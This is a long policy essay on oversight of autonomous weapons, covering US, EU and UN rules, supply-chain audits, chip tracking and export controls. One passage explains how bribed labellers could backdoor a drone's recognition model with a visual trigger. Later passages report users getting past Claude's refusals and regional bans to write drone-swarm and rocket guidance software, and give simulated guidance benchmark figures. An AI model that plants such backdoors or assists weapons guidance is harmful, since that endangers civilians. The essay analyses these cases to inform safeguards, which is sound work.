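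US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 revision was still current in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for an update because no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

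The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this review, and neither do certain supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The example drone would count as semi-autonomous, but the review would apply if its builder let the model choose among the objects it recognises. The 2012 text also prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets by themselves when communications failed. Under that rule, the drone at the barn has to break off unless it can tell the trucks apart.

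American diplomats defend the word "appropriate" by arguing that the right amount of human judgment differs between a ship's gun and a drone over a city. Critics answer that no one can violate a standard that has no content. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The objection to the Pentagon's power to rewrite the directive seems stronger, because any general rule for such different weapons will contain a vague word, but the body that has to obey a rule should not be free to change it alone.

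Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many countries in the UN talks have adopted it. Control appears to require more than judgment. The pilot exercised judgment when locking onto the truck, but once the link is lost, the pilot no longer controls the drone in the ordinary sense. The United States has resisted the phrase partly for this reason, since nobody controls an ordinary homing missile after launch either.

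*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines human control without requiring a live link. First, the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons, including moral ones, that matter to the people who design and use it. A drone that turns away when the truck proves to be an ambulance meets this condition even if its radio is dead. Second, it must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for its use. If a drone's crew never learned when the model fails, even a perfect link would not satisfy this condition. The definition explains well why a button alone is not control, but it would be hard to test in an arms inspection.

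Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI across the European Union, goes into the most detail. It covers "high-risk" systems, and their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
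- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

When software identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Law-enforcement and border agencies can be exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under national or EU law.

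A stop button that puts a machine into a "safe state" suits a factory robot, but a drone carrying a live warhead 80 metres above the ground has no obvious safe state. Its designer would have to define one, such as disarming the warhead and landing in a field the crew chose beforehand.

The Act does not require armies to do so, because it excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a supplier sells a recognition model for both border policing and war, the supplier has to meet the Act's requirements, but an army's use of that model for war remains outside the Act. Using a purely military model for policing, even temporarily, brings it under the Act.

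In the earlier example, a border agency bought a model to spot smugglers. The model is on the Act's high-risk list if it detects people at the border, but might not be if it recognises only vehicles. If it is on the list, the supplier has to build in the override and the stop function. The army that later loads the model onto armed drones also receives these functions, but may lawfully switch them off. The Act could therefore spread good designs to armies without requiring them to use those designs.

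Even the civilian duties do not apply yet. The rules for the high-risk list were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### The rules in early December 2026

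Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them.

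The UN conference on autonomous weapons ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision that most of the others want. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, named Russia as the blocker, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to both Russia and the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, which is hard to dispute, since it does not require any country to build even a basic safeguard such as an abort button.

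China's position shows that a single design element can determine whether a ban covers a weapon. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind: lethality, a complete absence of human intervention throughout the task, the impossibility of stopping the device once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and the ability to learn and to expand its functions beyond what people expect. If a ban covered only weapons with all five, an abort command would be enough to exempt a weapon. China could support such a ban and still build nearly any autonomous weapon an army would want, because few commanders would order one they could not stop.

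In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding and does not cover conventional weapons such as the example drone.

In the United States, Congress came closer than before to writing human oversight into law. The vehicle was the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft with a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main requirements. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds what a system must have:

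- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of how the system selected its targets.

These legal duties largely match the design elements in the table. The draft would also turn the Pentagon's review process into law, set up a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports a further proposed ban on using the technology to track or profile individuals in the United States. The title refers to the AI company's dispute with the Pentagon over contract limits.

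The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and it largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. In their one-page summary, Coons and Reed (2026) warn that the United States could lose its military advantage if it falls behind China and Russia, and that speed "must be matched with care". Under their bill, a system's verification would stay valid for three years, according to PolicyRisk's summary. This is a long time for software that developers retrain every few months, unless a retrained model needs a new verification. The draft also assigns realistic testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration wanted to cut by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association points out.

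Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that three House members from both parties proposed different rules in July. Their bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. The "or" weakens this requirement, because a supervisor with a veto would probably satisfy it. The bill's other main requirement, which goes further than the Senate draft, is that for five years commanders verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This addresses the problem of two people watching the same video, and it would also cover decision-support software. Missile defence would be exempt.

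Directive 3000.09 concerns weapons, so software that only draws up a target list falls largely outside it. The House version of the defence bill tried to close this gap by requiring the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially" influences decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons too, including the example drone as it flies today.

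None of this was law by early December. On July 14, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up the committee's bill, short of the 60 votes such motions need, according to LegiScan. The House passed its own version on July 22. On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. Their short announcement did not mention the rules on human judgment. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences. The research provisions in the House text include autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels and a plan for "drone-centric" reconnaissance formations.

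The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, and to describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Congress would learn of the exception but could not prevent it.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command could improve oversight by making one organisation responsible for training crews and collecting logs. But in December 2026, the main reason for it to do so was still a directive that the Pentagon could rewrite.

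### Careless crews and determined ones

Human oversight by design is aimed at the authorized user and helps most against carelessness. A confirmation step that shows the system's second most likely label can make a hurried pilot look twice, and a time limit can end an attack that has gone wrong after the communications link failed. The advocates' case depends heavily on how often people catch a machine's errors, which has to be tested in experiments.

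Human oversight by design helps less against an operator who means to break the law. An operator who wants to strike a clinic will confirm it as the target. Two-person approval forces the offender to find an accomplice, and logs create evidence, so both may deter someone acting alone. But neither deters a unit whose commander gave the order and also keeps the logs.

With a licensed customer, the result depends on who sets the limits. A supplier could restrict the smuggler-spotting model to a border region, require a person to confirm each alert, and ask for the logs. An army that took over the model would at least have to remove these features deliberately, and could no longer call the misuse accidental. But its engineers could remove them, and it might refuse to hand over logs of its operations on grounds of secrecy.

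Thieves and converters can ignore the safeguard almost entirely. Someone who captures the example drone intact and gets into its software can press the confirmation button or delete the confirmation step. Hobbyists have bypassed the no-fly zones in DJI's drones in much the same way. A converter decides which oversight features the weapon has, and an armed group that wants a drone to find and attack targets without a pilot will not install a button to call it off. Design laws could affect converters only through the companies that sell the parts.

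## The case for supply-chain auditing

The workshop that builds the example drone makes very little of it. Other companies supply the camera, chip, radio and motors. The recognition model is a free download that the workshop retrained on images a contractor may have labelled. Advocates of supply-chain auditing see each of these handovers as a chance to check. A buyer can ask what a product contains, a seller can ask who the buyer is, and an inspector can later ask both for their records. Audits might also reach people whom the other safeguards miss, since an armed group that would never install an abort button still has to get its chips from a supplier.

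"Auditing" can mean two different things. An army audits its suppliers to keep tampered or counterfeit components out of its own weapons, while a government audits exporters and their customers to keep its country's components out of other people's weapons. The paperwork can look the same, but the incentives are opposite. The army wants the truth about its drone and can refuse delivery if the answers are poor, whereas a chip smuggler wants the inspector to learn nothing. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis did not say which kind of audit they meant, but their essay in The National Interest is about the spread of weapons, so they presumably meant audits of exporters and their customers.

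### Keeping tampered parts out

Suppose an enemy bribes a worker at the labelling contractor. The worker takes 200 images of trucks from the 40,000 training images, edits a white diamond onto each truck's roof and labels the trucks "tree". The retrained model still recognises ordinary trucks and passes its tests, but it fails to recognise any truck with a white diamond. Engineers call this a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

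Searching for the edited images is a poor way to detect the tampering. An inspector who opens 100 of the 40,000 images at random has a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 200 edited ones, and might take it for an honest mistake. Testing the finished model is not much easier without knowing the trigger. But if the army knows who handled which images, a tip about the bribed worker is enough for it to start pulling drones out of service.

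A bill of materials records this knowledge in a structured list of a system's components and their origins. An executive order in May 2021 made software bills of materials US federal policy, and the Commerce Department then set seven minimum fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, its dependencies, the entry's author and the time of entry. That December, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a small piece of logging software inside thousands of products. Companies with good lists could look up whether they used it instead of having to search their systems.

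AI needs a longer list, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its training data and from the model it started as, neither of which appears in a list of code. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two common formats for software lists, added fields for both in 2023 and 2024. A short bill for the example drone might look like this:

| Part | Entry | Origin | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition model | version 14 and its fingerprint | the workshop, which retrained it in September | whether the file on the drone has that fingerprint |
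| Base model | a public object detector, with version and licence | a public model repository | the publisher's signature, if there is one |
| Training data | 40,000 labelled video frames from May to August | army units filmed them, a contractor labelled them | who labelled which frames |
| Supporting software | name and version of each library | open-source projects | known security flaws in those versions |
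| Computer module | chip type and serial number | a distributor | whether the manufacturer sold that chip to that distributor |
| Camera and radio | part numbers and firmware versions | two foreign suppliers | whether procurement rules bar either supplier |

None of these entries shows that anything is wrong, but the bill becomes useful when a problem is discovered later. If the contractor turns out to have employed the bribed worker since spring, the workshop can find every model version trained on that worker's frames and ground the drones that carry them. The supporting software should have a row for the same reason. Many robot builders rely on the free Robot Operating System, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, notes that many of the system's users admit to spending too little on cybersecurity. The training-data row also points to a possible problem unrelated to sabotage, because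 the frames all date from May to August and so include no snow.

### Signatures and data records

A supplier can fill in a bill of materials wrongly, through ignorance or on purpose. Model signing lets the recipient check part of that bill. The publisher computes a fingerprint of every file in the model, lists them in one document and signs it with a secret key. After downloading the model, the workshop recomputes the fingerprints and checks the signature with the publisher's public key, which exposes any change made after signing. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a shared tool for this in April 2025.

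A model signature covers only the file as it left the publisher, whereas attestation covers the software a chip is running now. When the workshop retrains the model, the weights change and the publisher's signature no longer matches, so the workshop has to sign the new version itself and record which model it started from. If the bribed worker has backdoored version 14 before the workshop signs it, the signature will still be valid.

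Only records made before the signing can cover that gap. In *AI Data Security*, guidance from May 2025, the US National Security Agency and agencies in several allied countries advise developers to track where training data came from, store fingerprints of it, and sign each trusted revision. For the drone, each of the contractor's employees would sign the batches they label. Nobody could then alter a finished batch unnoticed, and a bribed employee would leave a signature on the altered images. This record-keeping is routine for a large defence company but a burden for a front-line workshop that retrains its model whenever new video comes in.

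### What the Pentagon asks of its suppliers

American procurement law relies more on banning suppliers from certain countries than on inspecting components. The defence act for fiscal 2020 bars the Pentagon from buying drones made in China, or drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios or cameras, without an exemption or waiver. This rule would probably exclude the example drone, because Ukrainian builders have bought many of their parts from Chinese factories.

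Congress extended the approach to AI in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from the investment firm behind it, High Flyer, and from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran generally. The defense secretary can grant waivers case by case, such as for research or counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

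Enforcing this will be harder than enforcing a ban on Chinese radios. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a contractor could retrain one of its models and sell the result under an American name. The base-model row in a bill of materials would show the model's origin, but only if the contractor filled it in honestly.

Banning AI by country of origin also does little to prevent tampering, because an enemy can bribe a data labeller in the United States too. Section 1512 of the same act addresses tampering more directly. According to Legis1, a legislative information service, it gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for all its AI that addresses risks including poisoned data, counterfeit parts and unauthorized access.

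Requirements for bills of materials vary by buyer. In August 2024 the US Army decided to demand them in most new software contracts from February 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide requirement that software suppliers attest to secure development, and left each agency to choose what to ask for. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft for the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act would set up a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department. This would make bills of materials more useful, because a unit that learned of a faulty model could check whether its drones carried it.

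The Pentagon can also exclude a company as a "supply chain risk". It applied this label to Anthropic in 2026 in a dispute over contract limits rather than over tampering.

### Knowing the customer

Keeping a company's components out of someone else's weapon starts at the sale. A chip seller can check the buyer's name against government lists of restricted companies, find out who owns the buyer, and ask whether the order makes sense. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department published warning signs for sellers of advanced AI chips, such as a residential delivery address or a buyer that cannot show its data centre has enough power and cooling. The power test is simple and hard to evade. A thousand chips that draw 700 watts each need 700 kilowatts before any cooling, so a buyer with an ordinary office connection must be planning to run them somewhere else.

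A well-prepared buyer can pass these tests and then resell the chips. US prosecutors have been examining whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Whatever prosecutors find, a check at the point of sale cannot establish where a chip will be a year later.

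Customers can also rent computing power over the internet. Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 because they believe US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips but do not adequately address remote access to them. IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

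A cloud provider is better placed than a chip seller to check on customers. It deals with them every month, sees how much computing they use, and can end the service at once. But a provider that voluntarily reports a customer may lose that customer's business, so the bill relies heavily on goodwill. Protected enclaves also hide a customer's computation from the provider, so a government that requires both encryption in use and close monitoring will have to decide which to prioritize.

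None of this applies to the example drone. Its recognition model is small enough for the workshop to retrain on a single gaming graphics card, so no cloud provider would see the work.

### Visiting the customer

Governments can send inspectors to check on exports. Officials from the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security visit some foreign buyers before approving an export and others after delivery, to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. The bureau has reported more than a thousand such checks in a year. If a foreign government keeps blocking a check, the bureau can restrict further exports to the company concerned.

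An inspector can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample instead of counting them all. Suppose a customer received 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 500. If the inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95 percent. The calculation assumes the customer has no warning and no say in which chips the inspector picks. With a week's notice, the customer might borrow the missing chips back or forge their labels.

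In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the bill's March 2026 text, then before Congress, counts "periodic" on-site audits as a security mechanism but does not require them to be random or unannounced. Rehman says she has no legal background, but the omission is clear from the passage she quotes, and adding one word would fix it.

Employees may learn that chips have been diverted long before any inspector does. Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, the bureau would pay and protect people who report export violations. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. When chips are resold through a company that looks respectable, rewarding an accountant who reports the sale may work better than inspecting the data centre.

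### Asking the chip where it is

Location verification would replace some visits with a measurement. As in attestation, a trusted server sends the chip a random number and the chip returns it signed, but the server also times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer after 6 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, as the buyer promised, but not in Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,600 kilometres away and would require a round trip of at least 26 milliseconds.

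The signature stops a smuggler from leaving a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply in place of the missing chip, unless the smuggler has extracted the key. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves little because network congestion also causes delays, but the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. TechSpot cites the former engineer Tim Fist, who expects the method to locate chips to the country level, which is precise enough for an export rule.

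The US Chip Security Act would put such checks into law. The March text would require a mechanism for exported advanced chips that reliably shows whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, such as location pings or site audits. Sellers would have to report whenever it failed to confirm that a chip had not reached a prohibited recipient, which matters because the simplest way for a smuggler to avoid detection is to keep the chip offline.

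Rehman also objects to the timetable. The first mechanisms would be due a year after enactment, rather than the 2025 version's 180 days, and stronger ones might take about four years. The bill would allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Leaving this optional seems strange, given that the bureau had no information on where the chips were when TechSpot described the plan in 2025.

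In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who once designed chips, says Nvidia's own staff told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already built into the chips.

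The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also accuses the industry of circular reasoning for demanding proof at global scale before anyone may deploy the system. The campaigners have better evidence than the industry on whether an honest owner's chip can report its location, but a prototype is much weaker evidence about owners who are trying to cheat.

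The campaigners also argue that the checks would help American companies. Without the checks, the government has to choose between broad export bans, which push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous licences, which lead to more smuggling. If officials could see where chips went, they could approve more sales. This is the most attractive part of the case for auditing, because it gives honest customers a reason to welcome the checks.

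The bill advanced quickly in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first signalled support in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By December 9 the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. It was not yet law, but The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

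This safeguard would not cover the example drone either. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an earlier draft of the bill that explicitly excluded consumer hardware and "edge devices", which run AI locally rather than in a data centre. The exclusion is sensible, because a jammed drone could not answer a ping anyway. But it means the bill protects against a rival state training large models and does little to stop the cheap precision weapons that De Luca-Baratta and Curtis feared.

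### How export controls classify a model

Inspections and customer checks need a rule that identifies the relevant goods. A 2026 analysis by Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) shows that this rule is hard to interpret for AI models. Export-control lists describe military and dual-use goods by their technical characteristics. Most of these lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states. A model can be covered by the lists as software or as technology.

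Software needs a licence if it is on a control list, or if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, and could include algorithms, training data and trained models. It needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance or functions that put it on the list. Software and technology in the public domain are generally exempt. Catch-all rules cover unlisted goods bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

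An armed drone is a listed military item, so the tests can be applied to three versions of its recognition model: the public model the workshop downloaded, the version the workshop retrained on combat video and kept secret, and the version a supplier sold to a border agency for spotting smugglers.

| Test | Public base model | Secret combat version | Border agency's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially designed or modified for a listed item? | No, it suits any camera | Probably yes | Probably not |
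| Required for the listed item's performance? | Hardly, since many others would do | Probably, if the drone's guidance depends on it | Probably not |
| In the public domain? | Yes, so generally exempt | No | No |
| Covered by a catch-all rule? | Of little use, as anyone can download it | Rarely needed | Only for weapons of mass destruction or a military user under a UN embargo |

SIPRI observes that developers build their intentions into a model step by step as they select, label and package data, and that many arms producers collect their own data. A dataset of 40,000 frames of military trucks, filmed from attacking drones, leaves little doubt about its purpose. A general learning algorithm, by contrast, has so many uses that it would rarely count as "required", even if the finished model did.

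The other two columns show the gaps. A converter abroad downloads the exempt public model and retrains it at home. The retrained model would need an export licence, but the converter has no reason to export it, and the original download was not controlled. In the border agency's case, the supplier sells a civilian product to a civilian buyer. If the buyer's country is not under a UN embargo, the later transfer to the army breaks the contract but may not break any export rule. National rules can be stricter than the common standard, and the United States has wider military end-use controls for some countries, including China and Russia.

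The US government did try to control model weights directly. A January 2025 rule would have required licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models. The drone's model would have fallen many orders of magnitude below that threshold. In May 2025, just before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

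De Luca-Baratta and Curtis proposed to judge algorithms by what they can do instead of what their makers designed them for. Their main targets were algorithms that coordinate swarms, learn from several kinds of media and exercise analytical judgment, since these could automate a whole attack. Registered American developers would share sensitive work on a closed platform run by the National Science Foundation, and allies could join if they enforced similar standards. The platform would work like a customer check for research. It would also keep new work out of the public domain, so the public-domain exemption would not apply to it. A capability test would catch dangerous civilian algorithms that the "specially designed" test misses, but it would also catch many harmless ones, including software for warehouse robots.

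Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce. A company can email a model abroad, leaving customs no physical shipment to inspect, so SIPRI expects authorities to need specialised audits and digital forensics. Some companies do not realise that they are exporters. Smaller AI companies told Boulanin and colleagues that they seldom put dual-use risks high on their agenda, and that large companies were much better placed to handle such risks.

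SIPRI suggests that states publish how they interpret "required" and "specially designed", add particular technologies such as facial recognition to the lists, and widen military end-use controls to more high-risk buyers. Publishing interpretations would take little effort and would help honest companies most. Of these measures, only wider end-use controls are likely to reach the border agency's army. SIPRI also accepts that controls on every widely useful model and dataset would seriously disrupt AI development and trade, however they are drafted.

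### Audits and the four misusers

Audits are most likely to work on licensed customers, because the supplier knows who and where they are and they have a contract to lose. A supplier that reserves the right to visit can ask a border agency, for example, to show which machines run the model it uses to spot smugglers. The agency can still lie, but the supplier will decide whether to sell to it again.

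How much auditing hinders a converter depends on what the weapon needs. A state that wants thousands of data-centre chips must go through a few sellers, and location checks could make smuggling slower and more expensive. An armed group can still get every part of the example drone openly. UNODA warns that openly available designs and software can give existing weapons autonomous targeting or let them operate in swarms, and nobody audits these downloads. Investigators also keep finding Western chips in Russian weapons, despite controls on parts far less common than the drone's.

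Supply-chain audits rely on paperwork that thieves will not complete. An army can still make theft harder by auditing the contractors who hold copies of its model, and location data might reveal that a data-centre chip has been stolen. Once somebody has copied the weights, a bill of materials can at most help to show whose they were.

Audits help careless users more than one might expect. A commander who reads in the bill of materials that an aircraft's model was trained only on summer video has a reason to ground the aircraft in winter, or at least to order a test in the snow. But the bill of materials has to reach the commander, and armies tend to file such documents with the procurement office.

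## The case against requiring these safeguards

An army can fit an abort button or ask for a signed model without a law requiring it to. Opponents of such a law argue that the technology has already spread too widely for the law to control, that rules put those who obey them at a disadvantage, and that researchers and small firms would bear much of the cost.

### Already downloaded

Russia is the best evidence of how far the technology has spread. Sanctions have cut its arms makers off from most Western suppliers since 2022, yet its developers build military software on free Western and Chinese models. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, they adapt open-weight language models such as France's Mistral, China's Qwen and LLaMA from the American company Meta. They run these on their own closed premises, where no supplier can switch them off.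 For images they use YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a free family of models that find and label objects in a single pass, fast enough to run on a drone's small computer. Asia Times reports that Svod, a Russian system that combines satellite, drone and reconnaissance data for commanders, uses YOLO to find targets and adapted versions of Mistral and LLaMA to process written reports.

The image software matters more at present. On the scale engineers use to rate a technology's readiness, from 1 to 9 (proven in service), Russia's military puts its AI for images and sound at 6 to 9 and its AI for text at only 1 to 3, according to CSIS. A Russian research centre also gives defence companies and universities a free toolkit for training their own recognition models. Russian engineers could probably still train a drone to recognise a truck even if they could no longer download anything from abroad.

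American rules do not bind Chinese suppliers either. T2COM (2025), the US Army's training and modernisation command, cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that Russia builds a smaller version of its Shahed attack drone mainly with Chinese AI technology. Tucker (2026) reported in September for the news site Defense One that Russia was also using US-built AI for killer drones, cyberattack bots and fake news, and that the Trump administration was not acting on AI companies' warnings.

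A supplier that does act may be too late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a customer, probably a consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local models and kept running without Claude. Researchers are trying to make open-weight models that resist retraining, but this could not change the copies people already have.

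### What controls on weights and compute miss

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the usual controls would miss the most common military uses of AI even if everyone complied. It attributes this to a preoccupation with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which led governments to regulate how much computing power developers use and whether they release model weights, while armies were already using AI for surveillance and targeting.

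A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Almost no model reached that threshold in 2024. Developers have passed it since, but the rule is still poorly suited to military AI, because a small model built for one task, like the example drone's recognition model, often does that task better than a large general one.

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that limits on releasing weights fail because attackers can still recover some of a closed model's training data through queries, or imitate the model by extraction. Many military systems also start from commercial models that anyone can use.

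Khlaaf and colleagues think regulators should look at the training data instead. Commercial models learn from personal information that companies scrape from the web or buy from data brokers, and a targeter can use the same information to find a person. Israel's Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, which helped the army choose and locate targets in Gaza, relied on personal data. Khlaaf and colleagues treat them as a warning of what general commercial models could do, although these systems were not such models themselves. They also found no reliable way to remove the data from a trained model.

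Tests from September 2026 support the opponents' case on surveillance. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models tried to work out where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of their posts. Half of the best model's guesses fell within 20.1 kilometres of the user's home, and half of those by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, fell within 26.4 kilometres. Keeping the best model's weights secret would therefore protect these users very little.

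Khlaaf and colleagues want to separate military AI and personal data from commercial models. Under their proposal, developers would remove personal information from training data, military builders would have to trace every dataset and everyone who worked on it, and governments would examine whether armies can build models without commercial sources. They concede that a purely military model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data through its answers.

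This is a strong argument against relying on encrypted weights, but it also supports supply-chain auditing, since auditors trace data and labour. It overstates the threat of theft, because an imitation is usually worse than the original, and one of the attacks it cites recovered only part of a commercial model. Separation would also be expensive for the builders of the example drone, who save money by retraining a public model. A Russian workshop would ignore the rule.

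### An uneven spread

Advocates of safeguards can answer that simple recognition models are widely available but the ability to engineer a good weapon is not. Anthropic also had models write flight software for a simulated quadcopter. In one test, the drone started 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that was marked only in the first camera frame. The software had to track the vehicle and steer the drone into it without satellite navigation. The model got twelve launches per trial and could revise its code after each one. Another test required dropping payloads on a target. The table compares Anthropic's closed Opus 5 with Kimi K3.

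| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% of launches | 15% |
| Hit the vehicle at road speed | 47% of launches | 1.6% |
| Drop payloads within 5 metres of a fixed bullseye | almost all flights | 83% |
| Drop payloads within 5 metres of a slowly moving target | 76% of flights | 53% |

Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits from a large gap between closed and open models on guidance, and nobody has repeated these flights with real drones. Anthropic also expects the gap to close eventually. But the behaviour of people who misuse its products suggests the gap is real. Russian freelancers evaded its regional ban to build software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without an operator. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Both groups could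 have downloaded an open model for free, so they presumably thought Claude was worth the extra effort.

A supplier that monitors its customers can therefore gain some time, which is the minimum benefit De Luca-Baratta and Curtis promised, but it may not be much. Claude refused many of the Yemeni group's requests but not all, and by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. The group's one known test flight appears to have failed.

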